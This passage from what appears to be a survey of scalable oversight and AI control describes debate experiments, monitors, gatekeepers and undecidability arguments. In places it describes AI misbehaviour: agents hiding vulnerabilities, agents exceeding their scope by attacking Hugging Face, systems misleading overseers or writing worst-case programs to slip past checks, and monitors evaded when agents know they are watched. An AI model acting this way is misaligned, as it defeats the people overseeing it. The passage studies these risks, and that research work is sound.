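Debate theory mainly supports the second claim, and only if the judge's verdicts are accurate enough to serve as rewards and obfuscated arguments don't win. The first claim requires training to converge on good strategies and the agent to explore widely enough, because training can't reward an honest strategy that the agent never tries. For the third claim, Buhl and colleagues rely on continued training during deployment. The fourth claim is about the job rather than the agent, and debate can't establish it for a job in which a single dishonest answer could do irreparable harm.

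### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues tested this safety case's first requirement, that debate gives a weaker judge more accurate verdicts to use as rewards. Earlier results had been mixed. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped when the judge could not see the evidence, while Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found weak or no effects when the judge could see everything. When the judge cannot see the evidence, debaters can help simply by quoting it.

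Elasky and colleagues therefore let the judge see both the problem and the proposed answer. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the benchmark ARC-AGI-2. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. The baseline was consultancy, with the same proposer but no critic. The researchers did not require the proposer or critic to defend an answer it assessed as wrong, a requirement that had made consultancy look worse in some earlier comparisons.

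| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain in macro-F1 | Judge checks for itself (consultancy, debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
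| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked something out instead of just summarising what the debaters said.

The size of the capability gap does not explain which pairs debate helped, because the first and fourth pairs have almost the same gap on the same problems and debate helped only one of them. Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that held whenever debate helped. The critic was clearly better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic. Because neither condition held in either of these pairs, the experiment can't show which one matters more. Elasky and colleagues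 treat the explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs.

When debate helped, it mainly reduced the share of wrong answers that judges approved, by 7 to 10 points. This matters for training because rewarding wrong answers reinforces flawed reasoning. But the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions, so the size of the effect depends partly on wording.

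In these tests, most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, a single independent critique, and the back-and-forth that defines debate added almost nothing. In the three pairs that benefited, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate 94% to 99% of the time. The rebuttals might still be useful in training, which Elasky and colleagues did not test.

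### Advisers who try to agree

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, two advisers look for the source of their disagreement, and either may adopt the other's answer. The experiment used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions that exactly one adviser initially answered correctly. The adviser pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, and the judges were two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

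| How the judge decided | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Alone | 19.6% |
| After a debate | 49.2% |
| After reading two advisers who had not interacted | 57.0% |
| After disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| No judge: always accept the stronger adviser's first answer | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points, but the other rows make this less impressive. Because one adviser was always right, a judge who tossed a coin between them would have scored 50%, about the same as after a debate. A company that knew which adviser was stronger would have done slightly better by ignoring the discussion and trusting that adviser, though it may not know which is stronger, particularly for a new kind of question.

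The advisers also reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607, so the result depended almost entirely on whether the advisers persuaded each other of the right answer. On the hardest set of questions, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o often agreed on a wrong answer, and the judges scored about 38%, compared with about 57% when the same advisers never talked to each other. The experiment also assumes that both advisers are trying to find the truth. A judge that almost always accepts a consensus would offer little protection against a system trying to mislead its overseer.

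### Checking one model's answer

People usually have only one model's answer and no opposing debater. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) sets out when a person can safely accept such an answer by checking parts of it. The method needs checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model says to defend it.

Let q be the largest chance that a false claim passes a check when the person carries it out correctly, and let c be the smallest chance that she does carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

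q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The person starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it by 1/q̄ each time the claim passes a check. She rejects the claim if it fails any check and accepts it once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the largest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim.

This works because a false claim can't raise the score on average. The score is multiplied by 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄, and otherwise drops to zero. Since it starts at 1, its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20.

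Suppose each check would expose a false claim half the time, and the person wants δ to be 5%. If she never makes mistakes, five passes are enough, because they raise the score to 32. If she carries out only 90% of checks correctly, each pass raises the score by less and she needs six. A true claim then has to pass all six, and the guaranteed chance that she accepts it falls to 0.9⁶, or 53%. Adding checks makes her less likely to accept a false claim but also more likely to reject a true one.

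Random checks can take more work than checking everything. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule that a model has labelled free of conflicts. If the schedule has 100 requirements and violates one, each random check has a 1% chance of finding the violation. The organiser would need 299 random checks to reduce the chance of missing it to δ = 5%, but could verify the entire schedule with 100 checks.

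A more favourable example is a claim that two matrices, A and B, multiply to give C. A person can check this without repeating the multiplication by choosing a random vector r of zeros and ones and comparing A(Br) with Cr. If the claim is false, the two differ at least half the time. For matrices with 100 rows and columns, computing the full product takes a million multiplications of individual numbers, while each check takes at most 30,000.

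Zhang and colleagues compared five of these checks with a full multiplication, giving the person the same total effort for each. Their targets were at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim and at most a 10% chance of rejecting a true one. The five checks met both targets, with limits of 3.3% and 8.9%. The full multiplication missed the first target, at 6.2%, because the person was more likely to make a mistake. But these figures depend on assumptions about how mentally demanding each procedure is. If the full multiplication were half as demanding, it would meet both targets too.

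Zhang and colleagues ran simulations, without human participants, in which one model questioned another. The answers that the questioning model accepted without revision were more accurate for some pairs of models but not for others. The main practical difficulty is finding suitable checks, which come with schedules and matrices but not with most advice.

### When the verdict is right but the debate still misleads

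This measure considers only the judge's verdicts, and Holland and colleagues show that it can miss other beliefs the judge forms during the debate. Suppose a debater argues correctly that a bridge is unsafe, but chooses evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the right verdict on safety but also comes to believe that neglect was to blame, which was not the question under debate.

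They prove that this can happen in an earlier version of debate by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. One debater goes through a long calculation and reports the probability of each step's result. A cross-examiner can object to any report, and the judge settles the dispute by sampling that step many times. Small errors are inevitable, so the judge has to tolerate some. A debater who knows a hidden fact, such as who was to blame, can make every report slightly too high or too low depending on that fact.

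A bias below 1/(16d), where d depends on how strongly small errors affect the final answer, barely changes the debater's chance of winning. But the information it reveals can grow in proportion to the number of steps, until the judge's record of the debate reveals a substantial part of the hidden fact.

Holland and colleagues propose letting the cross-examiner also object to a consistent bias over the last W steps. This can expose a bias of about 1/(d√W), so the cross-examiner would have to review more than 256 steps to catch the biases that escape the original check. The remedy requires more work from the judge and covers only this one way of disclosing information. The result is theoretical, and they did not test whether language models do this.

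The protocol may also require a lot of work from the judge. In the most favourable case the theorem covers, d is 150 and the judge needs about 20 million samples to settle one objection. If the disputed step is a matter of human judgement, each sample is a person's answer. That number may be higher than necessary, since proofs usually leave generous margins, but even the standard formula for opinion polls requires about 350,000 answers to estimate a share to within 1/600, the difference the judge must detect here.

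### Adjusting caution after the fact

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, don't ask a judge for a verdict on each action. In their method, an agent proposes several actions, including a safe fallback such as doing nothing. Several weaker overseers score each action, and the system chooses the action with the highest value of

U − λΔ.

U is the agent's own score for the action, and Δ is the total difference between the overseers' scores for that action and for the fallback. The number λ sets how cautious the system is. After each action, someone finds out whether it did harm, and λ changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, α is the target rate of harm, and η scales the adjustment.

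With a target of 5% and an η of 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. λ therefore stays level when one action in 20 is harmful, which is the target rate. If harm were more frequent, λ would keep rising until the system always chose the fallback, and the harm would stop. Overman and Bayati use this to prove that the long-run rate can't exceed the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

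They tested the method on 300 software problems. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write three solutions to each, with different amounts of effort, and half the time told it to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough one. The fallback was the solution with the least effort. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each solution, and each copy saw only the proposed change and four random files. For comparison, the last column shows the expected result with no overseers, choosing the thorough solution at random just often enough to give the same rate of vulnerabilities.

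| Rule | Vulnerable solutions used | Problems solved | Solved with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to its targets, as the theorem predicts. But it solved only one to four more problems out of 300 than the random choice would, so the overseers helped little in telling good solutions from bad ones. The safety tax was also high, since at a target of 5% the system kept less than a seventh of the benefit of the more thorough solutions.

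The adjustment is more useful when conditions change, because a fixed random rule works only if someone knows in advance how often the agent misbehaves. In another test, Overman and Bayati raised the sabotage rate from 20% to 80% partway through. Their method stayed within about two points of its target, while a majority vote with an adjustable threshold went well above it.

The method needs a safe fallback and someone to discover the harm afterwards. A vulnerability that nobody finds would count as a success and make the system less cautious. Overman and Bayati also consider the method less suitable for very rare catastrophes, because it learns from failures.

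### Auditing what people understand

People can also lose oversight because there is too much to read. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect this to happen at AI companies long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. They cite Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, which means it completes most of a task while a person, who may not understand the work, supervises and approves the result.

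Under one proposal, independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as a new training procedure, and test the team responsible by questioning them at short notice, for perhaps 90 minutes. The team has to explain the design, the code and the research process in depth, without using AI to find the answers. At least one team member must understand each important part. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because researchers in general don't know.

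If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team understands it. Repeated failures would suspend the team's right to release anything. Individuals would not be disciplined, partly to give them less reason to cheat.

Auditors can examine only a sample. Seventeen random audits will find at least one failure 99% of the time if a quarter of the work would fail, but only 58% of the time if 5% would. Audits are therefore better at detecting a general loss of understanding than at detecting that a single team has lost track of something important.

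Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of such a loss in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. These declines are weaker evidence than they seem, because when people submit nearly three times as much code, the number of comments can rise while the rate per line falls. The share of changes without detected AI use that received a human review stayed at about 80%. But for accounts that submit changes in bulk, it fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to about 40% among projects active throughout. Nobody has yet tried the audits at a leading AI company.

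### Whether AI companies use these methods

Bodkin and colleagues also state, without citing a source, that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. A company could be using one without having said so publicly.

The claim is plausible for full debate protocols, since the published research on debate consists mostly of experiments like the ones above. It is too strong if "scalable oversight" includes AI-assisted judging in general. Overman and Bayati count Constitutional AI, in which a model judges outputs against written principles, as scalable oversight, and Anthropic has said it uses this method to train Claude. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it was starting to give the people who rate its models' outputs help from AI critics, which is similar to the single critique that accounted for most of debate's benefit in the tests by Elasky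 and colleagues.

### Variants and real alternatives

Debate, a single critique and the checks proposed by Zhang and colleagues are variants of one approach, which relies on the premise that judging an answer, with some help, is easier than producing it. If that were false for some kind of work, all three would probably fail.

Elasky and colleagues tested a version of this premise. In all five of their pairs, the stronger model was better at recognising right answers than at producing them. It solved 60% to 74% of the problems, but judged 76% to 91% of proposed answers correctly. Yet debate helped in only three pairs. The premise compares how well the same model does two tasks, while oversight also requires a weaker judge to benefit from the stronger model's ability to recognise right answers.

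Disagreement resolution resembles the other variants, but in practice it depends more on the advisers than on the judge. Its premise is that capable models trying to find the truth will usually convince each other of it. It is therefore an option for a weak judge with honest advisers, but a poor choice when the advisers' honesty is in question.

Calibrated conservatism is a more genuine alternative. Its guarantee holds even if overseers judge actions poorly in advance, as long as they score risky actions at least slightly differently from the fallback. Poor judgment only makes the system choose the fallback more often. The guarantee does depend on someone recognising harm afterwards, which is easy if a website goes down but hard if an agent has quietly falsified a research result.

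Unlike the other methods, comprehension audits test the overseers rather than the system. A company could combine them with any of those methods, for example to check whether people who rely on AI critics still understand the code they approve. But audits can't make the work easier to understand. If it were beyond human understanding, every team would fail its audit, and the company would have to stop.

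## What the failure of a method shows about the objective

Suppose the invented company tries a monitor that reads its agent's chain of thought. The team runs it on records of 1,000 harmful actions, mixed with ordinary ones. The monitor should miss at most 1% of the harmful actions, but it misses 8%. The team blames a bug, while a sceptic on the board concludes that nobody can oversee such an agent. Either could be right, but explanations between these two are also possible.

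### Five explanations for a failure

The company can check the possible explanations in this order:

1. The team implemented the method badly.
2. The method relies on a false assumption.
3. No method of that kind can work.
4. The objective conflicts with something else the company wants.
5. Nothing can meet the objective.

The later explanations would rule out more, so they need stronger evidence.

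To establish that the implementation was at fault, the team has to find the fault, fix it and repeat the test. For example, the monitor might have received only the first page of the agent's reasoning, and might miss only 0.5% when given the whole text. Details like this can matter a lot, as the wording of the judge's instructions did in the debate experiments by Elasky and colleagues. But a team that likes its monitor can keep finding bugs for years, so it should agree in advance how many repairs to attempt.

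A false assumption won't show up in the overall score, so the team has to test it separately. The monitor can work only if the agent's written reasoning gives some sign of the harm. The team could read the reasoning behind the 80 actions that the monitor missed. If the reasoning behind 70 of them gives no such sign, a better monitor of written reasoning would have missed those 70 too, and the company needs a method that doesn't depend on written reasoning to catch them.

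Three failed monitors might make the company suspect that no monitor will work, but they wouldn't establish it. Better evidence would be pairs of actions, one harmful and one harmless, that left identical records in the company's systems, because no monitor limited to those records could tell them apart. Santos-Grueiro's proof about behavioural tests uses the same reasoning, and it doesn't rule out methods that look inside the system.

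If the method succeeds once the company relaxes another demand, that demand and the objective probably conflict. For example, the monitor might miss only 0.5% of harmful actions if it were allowed to flag 10% of the harmless ones. Reviewers would then have to check about 1,000 actions a day, which would take 84 hours of work. With this monitor, the company could not meet its safety limit while keeping its team of reviewers small. Showing that every method faces this trade-off would require a proof, or at least finding the same trade-off in methods that work very differently.

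Only a proof can show that no method can meet the objective. The proof must cover every method, and its assumptions must hold for the company's actual system. Even then, it applies only to the objective as worded, so the company should ask whether a weaker version would be good enough.

### What a run of failures is worth

Failures can be evidence against an objective without refuting it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone is 70% confident that an objective is achievable. If it is, each method has a 30% chance of working. If it isn't, every method will fail. After n independent failures, the probability that the objective is achievable is

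a(1 − w)ⁿ / (a(1 − w)ⁿ + 1 − a),

where a is the initial probability and w is the chance that a method works if the objective is achievable. Three failures lower the probability from 70% to about 44%.

This assumes the methods fail independently. If three debate formats all failed because the judge didn't understand the subject, the second and third failures give no further evidence, so the probability falls only to about 62%, as it would after a single failure.

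The other assumptions matter too:

| Three failures, starting from 70% | Probability that the objective is achievable |
|---|---|
| Independent, each method 30% likely to work | 44% |
| One common cause | 62% |
| Independent, each method 5% likely to work | 67% |
| Independent, each method 60% likely to work | 13% |
| Independent, each 30% likely to work, but half of all trials too badly run to succeed | 59% |

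The failure of a long shot is weak evidence, and the failure of a method that experts expected to work is much stronger. It therefore helps to ask researchers before a test how likely they think the method is to work, because afterwards people who want to protect the objective will be tempted to call every failed method a long shot.

Failures can also show that an objective is harder than people thought. Suppose an achievable objective is equally likely to be easy, with each method 50% likely to work, or hard, with each method 10% likely to work. The average is still 30%. Three independent failures now lower the probability that the objective is achievable only to 50%, because they may mean that it is hard rather than impossible. But the chance that the next method works falls to 8%, compared with 13% in the simpler version. Someone can therefore remain fairly hopeful about an objective and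 still have good reason not to fund the next attempt.

No number of failed methods brings the probability that the objective is achievable to zero. One working method would prove that it is achievable, but proving that it isn't requires ruling out every method, including those nobody has thought of.

### "Solve this puzzle, then open the safe"

Some proofs do cover every method. The best known come from computability theory, which studies what programs can compute given unlimited time and memory. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is determining whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input. If a checker could do this, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, running forever if it predicts that the program will stop and stopping if it predicts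 otherwise. The checker would be wrong either way, so it can't exist.

If a program stops, running it will eventually confirm that. But no procedure can confirm, for every program that never stops, that it never will. If one existed, running both procedures side by side would always determine whether a program stops.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, applies this to a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. One rule is that a program must never open a certain safe. Suppose the assistant writes a program that simulates another program until that program stops, and then opens the safe. The assistant's program is safe exactly when the other program never stops, because then the simulation runs forever and the safe stays closed. A gatekeeper that could recognise every safe program could therefore also recognise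 every program that never stops, which is impossible.

Such a program can be short and easy to read. In another of Pérez-Acle's examples, a program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, but they haven't proved the conjecture, so nobody can currently certify that the program is safe.

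A more intelligent gatekeeper might find some answers sooner, but it still couldn't solve the halting problem. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) argues that an intelligent machine is still a physical device, and that under current physics no physical device can compute anything that an ordinary computer couldn't, given enough time and memory.

### Violations and compliance

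The gatekeeper can confirm any violation of the rule about the safe by running the program until the safe opens. But it can't always confirm that a program complies, because however long it watches, the next step might open the safe.

Pérez-Acle shows that two other rules are even harder to check, because no procedure can confirm every violation or every case of compliance. The first, a confidentiality rule, requires a program to publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it receives. If the two reports match so far, they may still differ later. If one is shorter, that run of the program may have stopped or may just be slow. The second rule requires that every customer eventually get an answer. Answering a thousand customers doesn't prove that the next will get one, and a customer who is still waiting may get an answer tomorrow.

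The difficulty comes from the words "never", "every" and "eventually", since no finite record can settle whether a requirement that uses them has been met. Pérez-Acle therefore advises people who want a guarantee they can check to require a visible action, such as publishing a signed statement before the system acts. A short record can then prove compliance. But the new requirement is only a proxy, because an agent could publish a signed statement before every action and still take harmful ones.

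### The cost of a time limit

A time limit of T steps makes the question answerable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation for T steps and see whether it opens the safe. It would be more useful if the gatekeeper could get the answer faster by reading the code.

Pérez-Acle proves that no gatekeeper can do this for every program without making mistakes. A program can run the gatekeeper on the program's own code and then do the opposite of the verdict. If the gatekeeper finishes with enough steps left for the program to do this, the verdict is wrong. A gatekeeper that is never wrong must therefore run for roughly T steps on some programs. A simulation with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps tested eight gatekeepers, each on a program written to defeat it. The one that ran the program for the full time was always right, and the other seven were always wrong.

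Finite memory doesn't make the task feasible either. A program with m bits of memory can be in only 2ᵐ different states, so a gatekeeper could in principle run it until it halts or repeats a state. For 100 bits, that could take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. Pérez-Acle proves that some programs force an infallible gatekeeper to take on the order of 2ᵐ steps.

These are worst cases, and random programs are much easier to check. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million of them, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, running each one for eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones, but running it for 128 steps missed none. Testing may therefore work well for an agent that makes ordinary mistakes, although its programs won't closely resemble random ones. But an agent that wants to get past the gatekeeper can deliberately write a worst-case program.

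### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

The gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program. Let P be all the safe programs, O the ones it is obliged to admit and A the ones it actually admits. It meets its obligations and admits nothing unsafe if

O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

where ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. For example, it could admit only programs that contain no instruction to open the safe. It would turn away some harmless programs, including the one that tests Goldbach's conjecture if the conjecture is true, but it would never admit an unsafe one.

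Engineers already use this approach. The eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before they run inside an operating system's core, admits only those it can prove safe. In proof-carrying code, each program must come with a proof of its safety, so the system receiving it only has to check the proof, which is much easier than finding one.

These gatekeepers also reject some safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured this for one very simple rule on small models of programs. The rule admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. Whether that is acceptable depends on O. A company that needs its agent to run a few hundred kinds of program may be able to find a checkable list that includes them all. If it insists on admitting every safe program, O equals P and the original impossibility result applies again.

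The fifth explanation therefore applies to a gatekeeper that must give a correct verdict on every program. If the company needs only certain programs to run and the safe to stay shut, the theorem points instead to a possible conflict between safety and the range of work the agent may do, which is the fourth explanation.

### From arbitrary programs to superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, had used the same construction to reach a much larger conclusion, that people can't contain a superintelligence. They imagined a program that runs an arbitrary calculation and then harms people. Anyone who could predict whether the program would cause harm could solve the halting problem. The paper attracted wide press coverage when a journal published it in 2021.

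The conclusion depends on a definition of containment that requires a control strategy to stop the system when there is reason to predict harm and to let it act otherwise. A gatekeeper that blocks every doubtful action therefore doesn't count as containing the system, though it would if the definition included only the first requirement.

The proof also assumes that a superintelligence could run any possible program and would have at least one harmful action available. The harmful action is essential, because a machine that can't open the safe can search for exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture forever without putting the safe at risk.

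Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricting the system and rejected the idea. Engineers can prove that restricted programs are correct, for example in train scheduling. But a superintelligence would need powerful sensors and information about the whole world to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change, and they think this rules out such proofs. That may be right, but it is a claim about which systems would be useful, and the halting problem doesn't support it.

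*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* acknowledges that people run billions of ordinary programs without any guarantee of safety and are confident "for all practical purposes" that these won't start a nuclear war. It doubts that this confidence carries over to superintelligence. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the argument does not rule out practical work on the foundations of AI safety.

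Fox also challenges the use of Rice's theorem, on which Alfonseca and colleagues partly relied. The 1953 theorem states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Fox concludes that the theorem can't in general settle whether a procedure could decide if an arbitrary machine is intelligent, contained or moral. Such a procedure may therefore be possible, though this is far from showing that one exists.

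### Does self-modification make certification impossible?

Gumbau Mezquita's preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves. It claims that "only Narrow AI can be certified safe forever", where "narrow" means that the system has stopped changing what it computes.

The central theorem states that, under certain conditions, no procedure can decide for every program whether it and its next version match, meaning that both are safe or both are unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita infers that no procedure can determine whether the next version will be safe, even when the current one is known to be safe. This doesn't follow. Comparing the two versions may be hard only because it is hard to tell whether the current one is safe, which in this case is already known.

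The preprint's own example shows the mistake. In it, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and self-modification turns every program into one that answers only the input 0. The next version is therefore always unsafe, so a procedure that always predicts "unsafe" is always right.

The claim that only unchanging systems can keep a certificate is also false. Suppose "safe" has the same meaning, but self-modification depends on the program's answer to the input 0. If that answer is even, the next version adds 2 to all of the program's answers. If it is odd, the next version never answers anything. This rule satisfies the theorem's conditions. A program that answers 0 to everything becomes one that answers 2 to everything, then 4, then 6. It never stops changing, and it is easy to prove that it will always be safe.

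Gumbau Mezquita also argues that oversight by another AI leads to an endless regress, because any AI able to audit a general system must itself be general and need auditing. But the proof assumes that every overseer rewrites itself in ways that can make it unsafe, and a company could use one that doesn't rewrite itself. Another theorem, about practical checks, is close to Santos-Grueiro's and covers only checks based on a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs, without any inspection of its code.

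The preprint identifies a real risk that a system will start using a new version of itself before the check on that version is complete, and act unchecked until then. The company can avoid this by making the system wait. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that anyone can decide, at least in principle, whether one fixed, finite system is safe, and that allowing only a small set of self-modifications can keep the theorem from applying, though this limits self-improvement somewhat.

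### The case that control is unattainable

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people can't fully control advanced AI. Gumbau Mezquita credits him with introducing "unverifiability" as a named limit on advanced AI and with identifying the regress in which each verifier must also be verified.

There is a serious case for this view that doesn't rely on the halting problem alone. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) starts by observing that as systems become more capable, their failures can do more damage, so society will tolerate fewer failures. Checking the systems also gets harder. If the acceptable failure rate were one in a billion, testers would need about three billion independent trials without a failure to confirm it. Proofs might replace the trials, but in the worst case they could take longer than the age of the universe. The worst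 case may be the relevant one, because a system trying to escape control would look for programs and arguments that its overseers can't check.

Yao goes further and claims that safe machine learning is a logical contradiction. Yao argues that people use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules for a task, but that teaching a system safety would require examples covering all the rules. The same argument would show that no classifier can learn to recognise cats, since nobody can write down all the rules for that either, yet classifiers do learn this by generalising from the examples they have. They still make mistakes, so the argument may count against perfect safety, but it doesn't count against keeping failures below a stated limit.

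Yao also argues that safe systems form a set of zero size among all possible systems, so finding one is like hitting an infinitely thin target. But the size of a set has little bearing on the chances of finding a member when there is a good method for doing so. Whole numbers also form a set of zero size among the real numbers, and anyone can find one by rounding. Nobody yet has such a reliable method for finding safe systems.

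The main reply to the pessimists is that overseers can reject anything that arrives without adequate evidence, instead of having to check everything the system produces. A cleverer system then has to provide better evidence. This works if the system can cause harm only through actions that the overseers control, and if the actions they can approve include enough useful work. A pessimist may reasonably doubt both conditions. Yao's paper allows the same reply, since one of the three options at its end is to limit AI to capabilities that people can verify. The disagreement is then about whether such systems would be useful enough for developers to accept the limit, which no theorem about computation can settle.

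### Großmann's three claims

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues more broadly against treating alignment as a problem that researchers can solve once and for all. It claims that alignment isn't well defined, that it isn't solvable even when it is defined, and that solving it wouldn't be enough.

On the definition of alignment, Großmann points out that people's values conflict and change, and that AI systems may change them. He also warns against judging alignment by results, and would rather set the target in advance. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Its developers might have thought it was doing exactly what they wanted. If transformers later caused severe harm, the system would be misaligned in retrospect if judged by results.

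This is a good reason to state objectives carefully, but it doesn't show that all of them are too vague to test. Großmann mentions a finding by the evaluation organisation METR that AI agents from OpenAI recognised that an attack on the company Hugging Face was outside their intended scope and went ahead anyway. METR called this misalignment, which it could do without a complete account of human values because someone had set the agents' scope beforehand.

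For the second claim, Großmann combines several kinds of evidence. Checking simple properties of common neural networks is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. Monitors miss things, especially when agents know they are being watched. Training rewards a proxy, and the knowledge that makes a model useful may also make it dangerous. These points belong at different stages of the diagnosis. A missed attack may only discredit one monitor, while an overlap between useful and harmful knowledge would mean that two demands conflict. Together, these points are a strong argument against a general guarantee, but they don't prove that no system can meet any safety objective.

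Großmann doesn't claim such a proof. He writes that "narrow, well-specified objectives can be achieved under restricted conditions", and that the worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify. He uses "not solvable" to mean that nobody can guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions of use.

He also answers the objection that approximate alignment may be good enough. Rare failures add up, and they can spread if AI systems copy themselves or compete. The invented company allows one harmful action every ten days. If a million companies ran similar agents with the same limit, they would together allow 100,000 harmful actions a day. A regulator would therefore need to limit the total as well as each agent. This makes the objective harder to achieve, but the regulator could still state and test it.

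The third claim is that well-behaved systems can still produce bad results together. Großmann cites a study of predictive policing in which software sent more police to an area, the police recorded more crime there, and the software then sent still more police. This could happen even when police kept accurate records wherever they went. He also cites experiments in which groups of AI agents did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethical ones. However, he notes that none of the studies of groups established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned.

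If Großmann is right, a company can meet its objective for each agent and still fail to meet one for the agents as a group. Meeting the first objective is still worthwhile, but someone has to state and test the second separately. Großmann concludes that alignment research remains useful, but that society should also invest now in monitoring AI's effects and making institutions more resilient.

### Certifying every system and building one that can be certified

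Many of these disputes turn on two claims that sound alike:

- No procedure can give a correct safety verdict on every possible system.
- Nobody can build a useful system and prove that it is safe.

The halting problem establishes the first claim for any safety rule like the one about the safe, but it doesn't establish the second. No procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop, but programmers often write programs that they can prove will stop, such as one that adds up a list of 100 numbers. An inspector who has to judge any program submitted has a much harder task than a developer who can choose which program to write.

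*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) makes this distinction central to its proposal. The paper accepts that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, and recommends building systems from components with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve them. It would also require every system to stop after a limited number of steps.

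An ordinary neural network already does this, because it performs a fixed number of calculations for each answer. Since its input also has a fixed size, someone could in principle check every possible input, but in practice there are far too many. A 40-character message, at eight bits per character, has about 10⁹⁶ possible values.

Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. A "judge" program checks whether each output of the network is acceptable, and if not, the system returns a harmless default answer. The complete system can then never produce an output that the judge would reject, whatever happens inside the network. It will be less useful if the judge rejects many outputs.

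The guarantee can disappear when developers run a network in a loop, as they do to make an agent. Each step still finishes, but the sequence may never end, so a judge that needs the final result may never receive it. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the agent to stop. They acknowledge that stopping doesn't make a system aligned, and that the main practical difficulty is writing the judge.

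That difficulty is large. A judge that looks at one answer at a time may approve several harmless answers that add up to dangerous instructions, a point Großmann also raises. If the judge must instead predict every consequence of an answer, it faces much the same problem as before.

The approach works best when the developers can specify the forbidden event exactly. Pérez-Acle notes that opening the safe is such an event and not a model of harm in general. A gatekeeper can guarantee that no program will open the safe, but the agent might still persuade an employee to open it.

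## Choosing a replacement, or holding back when there is none

The invented company's monitor missed 80 of 1,000 harmful actions, although the limit was ten. Of those 80, 70 left no sign in the agent's written reasoning. The company still wants oversight, so it has to find another method or decide what to do without one.

### Four checks on a substitute

A replacement has to work where the old method failed, fit the way developers train the system, require no more resources than they will commit, and be ready before they need it.

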